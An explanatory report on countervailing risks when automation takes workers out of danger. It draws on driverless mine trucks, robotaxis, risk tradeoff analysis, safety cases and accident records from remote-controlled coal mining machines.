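# Risks That Move Elsewhere When AI Takes People Out of Danger

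## What does it mean for a risk to move when people are taken out of danger?

Some mines now haul ore in self-driving trucks. With nobody in the cab, no driver can die when a truck hits another vehicle or goes over an edge. But trucks still break down, and someone has to walk up to a stopped truck to find the fault, repair it or bring it back. That person is then beside a machine that can weigh hundreds of tonnes and may start moving again.

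Keeping people away from danger is one of the oldest reasons for automating work, and it is a common argument for using AI in mines, aircraft, ships and road vehicles. A machine cannot injure a worker who is not there, but removing the worker can raise the risk to other people or create new risks. The target risk is the one an employer sets out to reduce, such as the danger to a driver. A countervailing risk is any risk that the same measure creates or increases, whoever bears it. One of the four kinds of countervailing risk is risk transfer, in which the same type of harm falls on different people.

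The pattern is older than AI. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in the Australian state of New South Wales, traces it through several generations of equipment. Remote control let operators stand clear of underground loaders that falling rock might bury, but some of those loaders crushed operators who stood too close while steering them. In longwall coal mines, where a machine shears coal from a long face beneath a row of hydraulic roof supports, automation took workers out of high-risk places, but a support that advances by itself can crush anyone in its way. The regulator expects autonomous equipment likewise to reduce the risk to some workers and "expose other workers to additional and different risks".

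### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, an explainer that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its staff, gives the example of water on a staircase, where someone could slip. A risk combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad that harm would be, and a statement of risk means little without both. HSE's example is that a worker in Great Britain has a less than one in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident at work in a year.

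A hazard puts people at risk only when they are exposed to it. Exposure covers who is within reach of the hazard, how many people that is, and how long they stay there. A wet staircase in a locked building is a hazard without exposure, so it puts nobody at risk until someone enters.

In its principles for judging whether employers have done enough, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells inspectors to assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as a healthy employee who spends exactly forty hours a week with the hazard, or a child who is always at home in the house nearest the site. If a hazard affects several populations, inspectors may need several such people. Automation changes whom they should imagine. When a truck is automated, that person changes from a driver who sits in a steel cab for a whole shift to a technician who spends far less time near the truck but is on foot,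 without a cab to protect her.

Safety engineers prefer to eliminate a hazard. When they can't, they reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains. Taking the driver out of a truck doesn't eliminate the hazard, because the truck has the same mass and travels the same roads. It changes only the exposure. A mine that replaced its trucks with a conveyor belt would eliminate the moving truck as a hazard, but would then have to deal with the hazards of the belt.

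Exposure also does not fall to zero, because people still enter a mine's autonomous operating zone, the marked area where machines may run without an operator. The NSW Resources Regulator mentions inspections, repairs, road maintenance, service vehicles, and operator changes on machines that people still drive. It tells mines to assume that an encounter with an autonomous machine could kill a person, or several people if it involves a group.

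### The person as victim and safeguard

An accident can kill a driver, pilot or deckhand, but the same person may also prevent an accident or keep it from getting worse. An employer who takes that person out of danger therefore also loses a safeguard. The NSW Resources Regulator points out that when operators leave the mine, the operation loses their sight, hearing, touch and smell, so a developing fault may go unnoticed until it causes a more serious incident. People on site also improvise repairs, put out small fires and pull injured colleagues clear.

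*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists what human drivers do besides steering. They cope with objects and events that no designer foresaw. They recognise when conditions exceed what the vehicle can handle, and stop or turn back. They coordinate with other road users and with services such as the fire brigade, none of which the vehicle's designer controls. They also follow the law and ordinary expectations of decent conduct. A driver who sees a large building on fire a few blocks ahead will probably take another street, but a robotaxi whose software does not recognise the situation may carry on and get in the way of the fire engines. Once the driver is gone, engineers have to build each of these abilities into the vehicle or find another person to supply it.

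In one case Koopman and Widen discuss, the missing safeguard was an ordinary one. A vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit the pedestrian too. After the robotaxi stopped, its software lost track of the pedestrian, and it pulled over to the side of the road with the person underneath. Koopman and Widen object most to the robotaxi moving again after it had stopped, since no vehicle should move off until someone or something has established where the injured person is.

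They also concede that human drivers make all of the mistakes they describe. Removing the driver removes tiredness, distraction and bad judgement as well as vigilance, so whether it makes the road safer depends on how often drivers cause harm and how often they prevent it. Prevented harm is harder to count. A crash that a driver avoids by braking early usually produces no report, so accident statistics tend to understate how much harm drivers prevent.

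### Where the risk can go

Countervailing risks can fall on five groups of people:

- Workers who remain on site, particularly those who do recovery work, which means going to a failed or stopped machine to repair, restart or retrieve it.
- Bystanders, who share a road, a stretch of water or the ground under a flight path with the machine and mostly had no say in its arrival.
- Remote operators, who control or supervise machines from a distance. They are out of reach of the physical hazard, though not of every harm that the work can do.
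- Displaced workers, whose jobs change or disappear. Here the harm would come through income and health, and no accident report would record it.
- Everyone exposed to a failure of the whole system.

System-wide failure has no close counterpart in work done by many separate people. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables many machines, or several safeguards, at once. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that stopped and blocked a street in San Francisco in 2023, apparently because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network they relied on. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen if an earthquake knocked out communications or traffic signals across a city, when the streets would be needed most.

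### Safety cases and their boundaries

In many dangerous industries, a company that wants to run a hazardous system must explain in writing why it believes the system is safe. It does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) adopts the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which calls for "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case".

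A safety case has three components: a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. For example, the claim might be that no driverless truck will strike a technician who approaches it, and the evidence might be test records for a switch that cuts the truck's power. The argument would be that the truck cannot move while the switch is off, that technicians can reach the switch without crossing the truck's path, and that they do use it, even on a cold night when production is held up. The test records support only the first of these points. Feakins and colleagues find this kind of gap in one published framework for AI, which places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two.

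Safety cases developed in Britain, largely in response to disasters. Feakins and colleagues say they were formally introduced in the nuclear industry in 1965, and *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces their spread from there. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 people and led British officials to design a new regime for major hazards. A chemical disaster at Seveso in Italy two years later prompted a European directive, which drew on the British ideas and required manufacturers to write safety reports. Then in 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea and 167 men died. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation.

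Wilkinson, who worked in offshore regulation, thought that companies learned more from preparing the case than from the finished document. As the new rules approached, one operator reconsidered where its crew slept. It put the living quarters on a separate structure, joined to the rest of the platform by a 70-metre bridge. It set the length by predicting how far the effects of a ruptured pipe would reach. The hazard remained, but the crew was less exposed to it. Wilkinson also insisted on involving the workforce, because workers know what happens in practice. In an automated mine, for example, they would know who walks up to the trucks.

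Sujan and colleagues report complaints that safety cases have at times encouraged a "tick-box" attitude, and that there is little evidence of how well they work as a tool for regulators. Wilkinson had seen poor installations whose documents made conditions look better than they were.

AI developers have taken up safety cases since about 2024. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, but object that safety cases for AI mostly argue from tests at the time of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation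 or nuclear power.

For risks that move, the most consequential choice in a safety case is where to draw the system boundary, which determines the machines, people, places and periods of time the case will consider. This choice comes before any of the evidence. A risk outside the boundary does not appear in the case, however large it is.

Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these delays harmed a person. In many cases the vehicle had stopped because it could not handle a situation safely, as its designers intended. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm from *malfunctioning* behaviour, so the definition does not cover a car that stops as designed and blocks a fire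 engine. The stop is a precaution if only the car is assessed, but a hazard if the rest of the street is included. Koopman and Widen look beyond the street and observe that robotaxis could raise total deaths by attracting passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects employers to consider the "full picture", including risks to other workers and the public, and warns them against looking at one hazard, location or period alone. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) gives a technical reason for this advice: engineers can reduce the risk of every subsystem as far as is reasonable without reaching the lowest risk for the whole system.

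The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), written for the nuclear industry, asks companies and regulators to weigh risks between workers and the public, and between present and future generations. But it also explains that a company's legal duty is narrower and covers only the risks and costs of its own business, although the nuclear regulator may consider some wider effects in its overall decision. A risk that moves to another company's operations can therefore drop out of the calculation even though it still exists.

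### ALARP and positive risk balance

That legal duty is called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road.

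Positive risk balance is the requirement that an automated system cause less total harm than the humans it replaces. Koopman and Widen connect it with a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission. They say the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise have made it the main measure in their public statements on safety. People disagree about whether a lower total should be enough when some people bear more of the harm.

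The tests can give different results. A fleet of driverless trucks might kill fewer people than human drivers did and still fail the ALARP test because the mine's operator declined to fit a cheap switch that would protect its technicians.

HSE's principles also cover risks that a safety measure moves. If the hazard is the same, as when a fan clears fumes from a workshop and blows them over the neighbours, the employer should subtract the added risk from the benefit. If the hazard is different, the employer must control the new risk separately, and should abandon the measure if the new risk, once controlled, would still exceed the old one. On this reasoning, a mine should subtract the danger of a truck striking a technician from the driver's gain in safety, and separately control the danger of the technician falling from the truck's ladder.

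Companies seldom present the removal of workers in such detail. They are more likely to compare the automated system with a baseline, meaning the way of doing the work that it replaces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this "no worse than a baseline" reasoning as a distinct type of argument. The number of people who no longer sit in cabs is easy to count and hard to dispute, but it measures only one group's exposure to one hazard. Whether it is evidence of greater safety depends on who still goes near the machine, who else the machine can now harm, and what the absent worker used to prevent.

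## How is a countervailing risk counted?

Risk-risk analysis compares the risk that a measure reduces with the risks that it adds. Economists and lawyers developed it for rules about food, medicines, pollution and cars, long before mines used driverless trucks. An analyst lists the risks that a measure changes, works out who bears each one, and weighs the increases against the reduction. If every harm on the list is a death, the analyst can do much of the weighing by adding and subtracting deaths.

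### Origins

*The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) traces the idea to the economist Lester Lave's book *The Strategy of Social Regulation* (1981). One of Lave's examples was sodium nitrite, a meat preservative that can cause cancer but also prevents botulism, a dangerous form of food poisoning. A ban would prevent some cancers but lead to some cases of botulism. American regulators had no common way of handling such choices. *A Survey of Safety Levels in Federal Regulation* (Lave and Romer, 1981) describes eight frameworks for regulating health and safety and notes that Congress gave agencies immense discretion over their safety goals.

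In Lave's example, the people who eat cured meat bear both risks. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, added cases in which a measure protects one group but endangers another. In 1981 two analysts compared nine systems for controlling the radioactive liquids and gases that French nuclear plants release in normal operation. With eight of the nine, the workers who installed or monitored the system received a larger dose than it spared the public, and with two of them the ratio was 400 to 1. Whipple objected that regulators seldom considered the risk to workers. He saw nothing inherently wrong with such systems, because workers and the public differ in what they know about a danger, whether they have agreed to it and whether anyone pays them for it.

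Whipple also reported an estimate, based on West German data, that making and installing about $33 million worth of safety equipment caused one death, or the equivalent in injuries. Past some point, buying more safety equipment would therefore do more harm than good. The figure is decades old, but people still have to build the sensors, radio masts and control rooms of an automated mine.

### Four kinds of countervailing risk

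In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) turned these cases into a general method called risk tradeoff analysis. They sort countervailing risks by whether the harm is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. This gives four kinds, which the table illustrates with invented examples from an automated mine. In each example, the target risk is a driver's death in a truck accident.

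| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset: a former driver, now a technician, dies when a truck moves off during a repair. | Risk substitution: a former driver, now in a control room, falls ill after years of night shifts at a screen. |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer: a driverless truck hits a surveyor who never drove one. | Risk transformation: a fire that a driver would have put out spreads, and the smoke harms people in a nearby town. |

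Cases outside automation fit the same scheme. In the early 1980s American regulators considered recalling some General Motors cars to inspect a part in the axle. Lave calculated that over the car's remaining life the part was less than a tenth as dangerous as driving a few miles, so the trip to the dealer would have been riskier than the fault. This is an offset, because the recall would have exposed the same owners to the same kind of harm. Regulators made a substitution when they required a fire-retardant chemical in children's pyjamas, because it protected children from burns but may have raised their risk of cancer.

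Recycling lead from old batteries can transfer lead poisoning to smelter workers and their neighbours. Graham and Wiener's example of a transformation is fuel-economy rules, which reduce air pollution but also encourage smaller cars that protect people less well in a crash. Rascoff and Revesz point out that largely the same people breathe exhaust and travel in cars, so whether they count as two groups can depend on the analyst's choice.

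The danger of being under a truck when it moves is an offset if a mine fills its recovery jobs with former drivers, and a transfer if it hires contractors. The number of deaths may be the same either way, but the mine's managers are more likely to hear about an offset, because their own employees can compare the new job with the old one. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of Graham and Wiener's book, singles out this "omitted voice" problem as their most powerful explanation for bad decisions. Regulators easily disregard a risk that is spread thinly over many people, especially if those people are outside their remit. A mines inspector would investigate a technician's death, but smoke in the town might be another agency's responsibility.

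### Weighing unlike risks

Sorting the risks does not settle which of them matters more. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, lists the attributes that he and Graham thought an analyst should compare:

- probability
- severity
- the population at risk
- uncertainty
- the type of impact
- timing
- how fairly the risk is distributed.

The truck accident and the smoke differ on nearly every factor in Graham and Wiener's list. An accident kills at once, and investigators can name the victim. Smoke may make people ill years later, and perhaps nobody will establish which illnesses it caused. The driver is an adult who took the job, while the townspeople include children. An analyst can use the list to decide what to consider, but not to determine how much illness in the town would outweigh one driver's life.

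Even when both harms are deaths, the total can hide large differences in risk. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, quotes the US road safety regulator's figures for airbags. By early 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 lives saved for every death. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about five for every death. The combined ratio of about 33 to one would have given parents little idea of the danger in the front passenger seat.

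Graham and Wiener compare this kind of choice to a frontier. With a given technology, more protection against the target risk means less protection against the countervailing risk. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. An airbag that adjusts to the size of the passenger, or a rule that children ride in the back, can protect both groups. Graham and Wiener call such changes "risk-superior".

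Engineers face a similar choice with driverless trucks. If they program a truck to stop for anything it can't identify, it will hit fewer people, but it will also stop more often for dust or a tumbling rock, and each unnecessary stop may send a technician out on foot. Making the truck less cautious would reduce the danger to the technician but increase the danger to anyone in the road. Better sensors, or a way to restart the truck safely from a distance, could reduce both risks.

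Analysts also need to decide where to stop, because side effects have side effects of their own. In 1998 Wiener argued against both refusing to accept any countervailing risk and ignoring them all. He proposed keeping down the combined cost of analysis and of the mistakes caused by too little analysis. By 2020 he was recommending that analysts pursue a remote effect only when knowing about it could improve the decision enough to justify the study and the delay. This is sensible, though an analyst has to guess the size of an effect before deciding whether to measure it. Esty had a broader complaint, that the book's advice to "treat the whole patient", as a doctor should, was "too abstract to be really useful".

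### Are the side benefits missing?

Rascoff and Revesz agree that regulators should consider side effects, but object that people who use risk tradeoff analysis look only for harmful ones. Measures can also bring "ancillary benefits", or reductions in risks other than the target. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who counts the side harms but not the side benefits will make almost any measure look worse than it is.

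Rascoff and Revesz blame the method's history. It gained influence in the United States during two campaigns against regulation, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and after the Republican victories in Congress in 1994. They describe how the White House budget office held up a workplace health rule in 1992, arguing that its cost would reduce workers' incomes and so damage their health. Congress's auditors found that the office had used the technique incorrectly and to get around a legal ban on weighing costs against benefits, and the office backed down.

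Counting a countervailing risk can support a measure as well as undermine it. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted stricter limits on ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs. Industry groups replied that this ozone also blocks ultraviolet light, so removing it would cause some skin cancers and cataracts. A federal appeals court ordered the agency to consider this harm. The agency did so, and in 2001 it proposed keeping the stricter limits because the added harm was negligible compared with the benefit, although two critics thought it had given the evidence too little weight.

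Graham and Wiener mentioned side benefits in 1995 but expected them to be rarer than side harms. They reasoned that well-organised groups push risks onto people who have no say, while nothing comparable pushes benefits towards them. They thought officials might even reduce a benefit that nobody had lobbied for. Rascoff and Revesz answer that this reasoning could apply only to transfers and transformations, where the harm falls on different people. They see no reason for officials to work to remove a side benefit, and often no way to do it. A power station that emits less sulphur dioxide may also emit less greenhouse gas, and a regulator could hardly keep one improvement and cancel the other.

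Wiener replies that the 1995 book called for a full analysis of both countervailing harms and "co-benefits". Lofstedt and Schlag (2016), in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, confirm that the method's main proponents have said this repeatedly, but note that the book's case studies concentrated on harms. They defend this emphasis, arguing that regulators tend to play down the risks of their own proposals. Their example is a Swedish government bill on chemicals, which promised benefits to health and industry without discussing what might replace the chemicals it restricted.

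A company that sells or buys automated machines has good reason to mention every side benefit. A driverless truck that always keeps to the speed limit may be safer for everyone near it, and drivers who no longer travel to a remote mine can't die on the way there. These benefits belong in the count, but so do the side harms, which the company has less reason to look for. Rascoff and Revesz propose treating good and bad side effects equally, which works against bias in either direction.

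### How common are real tradeoffs?

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, doubted that such tradeoffs were as widespread as proponents of the idea suggested. They searched the environmental and health literature for cases described as tradeoffs and concluded that only a small number were real ones. In many of the rest, a safer alternative had been available when the regulators acted. In others, the supposed new risk did not exist or never materialised.

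Lofstedt and Schlag describe two of the disputed cases. In the first, Hansen and colleagues found too little evidence for the claim that banning asbestos would lead to worse brake linings and more road deaths. In the second, they called the danger to workers who clean up hazardous waste hypothetical because they found no statistics on deaths or injuries.

In a comment titled *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, Graham and Wiener (2008) objected to how Hansen and colleagues had chosen and classified the cases. They said Hansen and colleagues had overlooked a federal court decision that supported the brake-lining claim. In their reading, Hansen's own data showed many tradeoffs that deserved attention. Hansen and Tickner (2008) defended the original article in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*, and Graham and Wiener (2008) replied again in *Empirical evidence for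 risk-risk tradeoffs*.

In 1998, Wiener cited two published estimates of deaths among waste workers. But he also conceded that some claims of tradeoffs were "no doubt exaggerated", and that the one about waste workers needed a correction. A cleanup worker without that job would probably have another with its own dangers, so an analyst should count only the difference in risk between the two jobs.

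Part of the disagreement is about what to call an avoidable risk. Suppose a technician dies because a mine did not install a cheap switch that would have kept the truck still. Hansen and colleagues would call this poor planning, since a safer alternative existed, while Graham and Wiener would call it a countervailing risk that a better design would have removed. Under either view, the mine is still responsible for looking for the danger beforehand. Hansen and colleagues say that decision-makers should always consider reasonable tradeoffs and try to reduce them.

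The cases can't show how often tradeoffs occur, because they came from a literature about tradeoffs. Estimating the frequency would require following a representative sample of safety measures, including those that nobody had complained about. Whipple admitted in 1985 that no one knew how common such cases were. He thought that many measures, if not most, worked without any conspicuous shift in risk, and nothing in the 2008 exchange overturns either point.

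The argument has since moved to proposals for cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, list the side benefits and countervailing risks of each climate policy together before trying to weigh them. They stress that a countervailing risk is not in itself a reason to do nothing. It may be small compared with the target risk, and if it is large, a different measure may be the answer.

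Critics say that risk-risk analysis favours the technology under discussion, neglects risks that are hard to measure and leaves out public values. *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM* (Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener, 2026) replies that a good analysis compares several options, includes risks that nobody can quantify, such as international conflict, and considers who bears each risk and whether they find it acceptable. The paper also says that the method does not impose a decision rule or a single measure of harm.

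This answers the charge of narrowness, but it has drawbacks. A method that works with any set of values cannot settle disagreements between people with different values. If an analyst quantifies some risks and describes others in words, readers may still add up the numbers and skip the descriptions.

### Expected deaths in an invented mine

Individual risk is the chance that one person in a given group will die from the hazard in a year. Multiplying it by the number of people in the group gives the group's expected deaths per year, and adding up the groups gives the total. For an accident that would kill many people at once, it is easier to multiply its chance in a year by the number of deaths it would cause. In symbols, the total *E* is

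*E* = *n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + … + *pK*

where each *n* is the number of people in a group, each *r* is their individual risk, *p* is the yearly chance of the large accident and *K* is the number of people it would kill.

The numbers in this example are invented. A mine has 100 truck drivers, who each face a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying at work in a year, and 50 other pit workers, who each face a 1 in 10,000 chance. The mine then automates its trucks. The drivers leave, and the mine hires 15 recovery workers, who each face a 4 in 10,000 chance. The risk to each of the other pit workers rises to 1.2 in 10,000. The trucks also cross a public road that 2,000 people use, and automation adds 5 in 10 million to each person's risk. There is also now a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 20 people, perhaps because a faulty software update affects many trucks at once.

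| Group or event | Expected deaths per year before | Expected deaths per year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 100 × 0.0002 = 0.020 | 0 | −0.020 |
| Recovery workers | 0 | 15 × 0.0004 = 0.006 | +0.006 |
| Other pit workers | 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 | 50 × 0.00012 = 0.006 | +0.001 |
| Road users (added risk only) | 0 | 2,000 × 0.0000005 = 0.001 | +0.001 |
| Large accident | 0 | 0.0001 × 20 = 0.002 | +0.002 |
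| **Total** | **0.025** | **0.015** | **−0.010** |

Before automation, the expected number of deaths at the mine was 0.025 a year, or one every 40 years on average. Automation lowered it to 0.015 a year, or one every 67 years. An owner who counts only the drivers would claim a reduction of 0.020 deaths a year, twice the true reduction of 0.010, because that count leaves out the 0.010 deaths a year added by the countervailing risks.

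The total falls even though some people are in more danger. Each of the 50 pit workers faces 20 per cent more risk. Each recovery worker faces twice the risk that a driver used to face, and the recovery workers' expected deaths are lower than the drivers' were only because there are far fewer of them. The pit workers' figure of 1.2 in 10,000 also leaves out the large accident. If all 20 victims came at random from the 65 people on site, including that accident would raise each pit worker's risk to about 1.5 in 10,000, or 50 per cent more than before automation.

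Side benefits would count in the same way. If the driverless trucks were better than human drivers at avoiding people, the pit workers' risk might fall to 0.8 in 10,000 instead of rising. The new total would then be 0.013 and the saving 0.012, which is better but still well short of the 0.020 that the owner would claim by counting only the drivers.

The sum also counts the departed drivers' risk as zero, as though none of them would work again. Wiener's point about waste workers applies here too. If all 100 drivers moved to jobs with the average British risk of a fatal accident, below one in 100,000 a year, they would add less than 0.001 expected deaths a year to the total. If they all drove trucks at a similar mine instead, they would add 0.020, and moving them would have prevented no deaths.

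The result also depends on the baseline. The table compares the automated mine with the mine as it was, but the owner could have kept the drivers and fitted the trucks with automatic brakes. Suppose the brakes would halve the drivers' risk and change nothing else (this figure is also invented). The drivers would then account for 0.010 expected deaths a year and the pit workers for 0.005, a total of 0.015. The automated mine has the same total, but it also puts recovery workers at risk, adds danger on the public road and could kill 20 people at once.

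### Rare disasters and the F-N curve

Two mines can have the same expected deaths even if one loses a single worker every few decades and the other loses an entire shift after centuries without a death. An F-N curve shows this difference by plotting how often (*F*) accidents kill *N* or more people.

Suppose that every accident in the invented mine kills one person, except the large one. Before automation, the curve starts at 0.025 accidents a year for one or more deaths and drops to zero at two. After automation, it starts lower, at 0.0131, but continues at 0.0001 a year from two deaths to 20, forming what engineers call a tail. Adding up the curve's height at every value of *N* gives the expected deaths again, a total that includes the tail but doesn't show its shape: 0.0131 at one death, plus 0.0001 at each of the next 19 values, makes 0.015 a year.

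Whipple gives a historical example of the same change, from many small losses to a few large ones. American dams stopped most floods, so people felt safe enough to settle downstream. When a rare flood was too big for the dams, it did more damage than floods had done before anyone built them. It is a matter of judgement whether a society should mind rare, large losses more than the average loss implies. Lathrop, in *Evaluating Technological Risk* (1981), treats the possibility of catastrophe separately from the expected number of people harmed.

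The risk of a large accident is also the part of the estimate with the least evidence behind it. If such an accident were six times as likely as assumed, at 6 in 10,000 a year, it would account for 0.012 expected deaths instead of 0.002, and the total would be 0.025, the same as before automation. The saving would also disappear if the risk to either the recovery workers or the pit workers were about 2.7 times the assumed figure, or if the added risk to road users were 11 times as high.

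The estimated chance of the large accident needs more scrutiny than the figures for recovery and pit workers, even though smaller errors in those figures would be enough to reverse the result. Those workers have accidents often enough for an industry to collect useful statistics on injuries and near misses, but the large accident leaves almost no record until it happens. Suppose 100 such mines operate for ten years. If the chance of the accident at each mine is 1 in 10,000 a year, there is a 90 per cent probability that none of them will have one. If it is 6 in 10,000, the probability is still 55 per cent. A decade without a disaster would therefore do little to show which figure was right.

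### What the sum leaves out

Deaths are the easiest harm to count, but counting only deaths leaves out injuries and illness. Recovery workers can lose fingers, drivers can ruin their backs on rough roads, and remote operators can become ill. The German estimate that Whipple quotes includes injuries by treating 6,000 lost working days as equal to one death. At that rate, if automation caused 60 more lost days a year across the whole mine, it would cancel the saving of 0.010 deaths a year. If it instead spared the drivers 60 days of back trouble a year, it would double the saving. Deaths at a single mine are so rare that injuries can easily decide the result, which then depends on whether 6,000 lost days is a reasonable equivalent for one death.

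Single figures also hide uncertainty. An analyst may be able to say only that the chance of the large accident is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Automation saves 0.012 lives a year at the lower end of that range and adds 0.008 deaths a year at the upper end. Reporting only the middle estimate would suggest a precise saving when the mine may not have become safer. A range is less convenient for an owner who wants to announce an improvement, but it shows the owner what to investigate, in this case how one fault could reach many trucks.

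The arithmetic also doesn't distinguish between people. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* observes that a single summary measure can simplify a lot of data, yet dissatisfy anyone who thinks some people deserve special protection. Consent is one reason to count people's risks separately. A recovery worker can learn about the danger, ask for higher pay or refuse the job, at least if there is other work nearby. The 2,000 people on the public road probably never agreed to share it with driverless trucks, and the mine doesn't pay them for the risk.

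## What happened in mines when operators left their machines?

Two kinds of mining machine have run without anyone on board long enough to have an accident record. American coal mines began steering coal-cutting machines by remote control around 1970, and mines in Chile and Australia began using the first commercial driverless haul trucks in 2008. Both changes moved operators away from known dangers but left people on foot or in smaller vehicles near the moving machines.

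### Remote-controlled coal cutters

A continuous mining machine cuts coal with a rotating drum at the front and carries it away on a conveyor at the back. It works at the face, where the tunnel ends in solid coal. Each cut exposes new roof, which can fall until a crew puts bolts into it. Operators used to sit in a compartment on the machine, under a canopy that protected them from falling rock.

American law forbids anyone to work or travel under unsupported roof, so the operator's compartment could go no farther than the last row of bolts, which limited a cut to about 6 metres. With remote control, the operator could stay under bolted roof and send the machine ahead. *Ground Control Safety Analysis of Extended Cut Mining*, by Bauer, Pappas and Listak of the US Bureau of Mines, examined the results. Mines asked regulators to approve cuts of up to 15 metres, because a machine that cuts deeper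 spends less time moving between faces. One estimate put the gain in output at 4 per cent for a 9-metre cut and 10 per cent for an 18-metre cut. Between 1985 and 1991 the number of mines with approval rose from 59 to 316, while the total number of underground coal mines fell by about a third.

Remote control therefore took operators out from under the canopy and led mines to leave more bare roof standing for longer. In *Reducing Acute Injury From Mine Roof Failures During Remote-Control Mining of Extended Cuts*, Bauer and Steiner wrote that operators were now farther from the immediate hazards of the face but free to stand wherever they could see best. They concluded that crews were more exposed to some known hazards and also faced new ones. Their main concerns were rock falling from the roof and walls, and other moving equipment.

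Deaths from 1988 to 1992 fit that description. Bauer, Pappas and Listak read the official report on every fatal roof fall in those five years and separated the falls caused by deep cuts from the rest.

| | Deep cuts | Other roof falls |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 17 | 57 |
| Average depth of cut | 10.0 m | 5.1 m |
| Average area of the fall | 108 m² | 39 m² |
| Victims who were beyond the permanent roof supports | 53% | 35% |
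| Victims who operated or helped with a cutting or loading machine | 41% | 28% |

Deep cuts caused 23 per cent of the deaths, and about 22 per cent of mines had approval to make them in 1991. The similarity of these percentages is weak evidence that deep cuts were no more dangerous than ordinary ones. Only 12 per cent of mines had approval in 1988, so the average for the period was lower than 22 per cent. The approval figures also don't show how many deep cuts each mine made. Seven of the 17 deep-cut victims died in mines that had no approval, and four more died in cuts deeper than their mine's approval allowed. The other 57 deaths include some that happened away from the face, such as one during the clean-up of an earlier fall.

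The numbers are also so small that a single event or year can distort them. Ten of the 17 deaths came in 1990 and none in 1992. One collapse of about 1,000 square metres greatly raises the average area of the deep-cut falls. Without it, the average is about 49 square metres, not much more than for the other falls. Bauer and colleagues warn that their results may not be statistically significant. A fair test would compare deaths per hour of work, or per tonne of coal, under each method.

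The 11 deaths in unapproved cuts suggest that the cab had also protected people by giving operators a strong reason not to cut too deep, because they would go under the unsupported roof with the machine. Remote control removed that deterrent, so enforcing the depth limit depended more on supervisors and inspectors. Even so, about half of the victims of deep-cut falls had themselves gone beyond the supports.

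### Crushed beside the machine

Operators on foot could also be hit by the machine they were steering. In *Final Rule on Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines*, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reported that these machines had pinned, crushed or struck 35 miners to death since 1984. The full text of the rule, *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015), counts 34 deaths through 2013 and about 238 injuries that MSHA thought sensors could have prevented. The last death was in February 2014. MSHA's review covered all continuous mining machines, including those with the operator on board, so the deaths can't all be attributed to remote control.

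A group commenting on the rule told MSHA that the people killed were all machine operators, their helpers or maintenance workers. Operators were less likely to die in the cab but more likely to die beside it, which Graham and Wiener call a risk offset.

*Effect of Operator Position on the Incidence of Continuous Mining Machine/Worker Collisions* (Bartels, Ambrose and Gallagher, 2007) examines why operators fail to get out of the way. It cites an MSHA average of 284 accidents a year with remote-controlled machines between 1999 and 2004. This count is much broader than the 238 injuries in 30 years, which include only injuries that sensors could have prevented. Most of the victims were standing within the machine's turning radius.

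In a laboratory experiment, ten men from local mines stood, squatted or knelt, and moved away as fast as they could when a light came on. The researchers recorded these movements and replayed them in a computer model, next to a machine that was starting to turn. The machine hit the simulated operator in 10,254 of 14,308 runs, and about 70 per cent of the hits came within half a second. The risk was eight times as high at the fastest turning speed as at the slowest. All the simulated operators started within 0.9 metres of the machine, so the experiment shows how little chance operators have of escaping at that distance, but not how often real operators stand that close.

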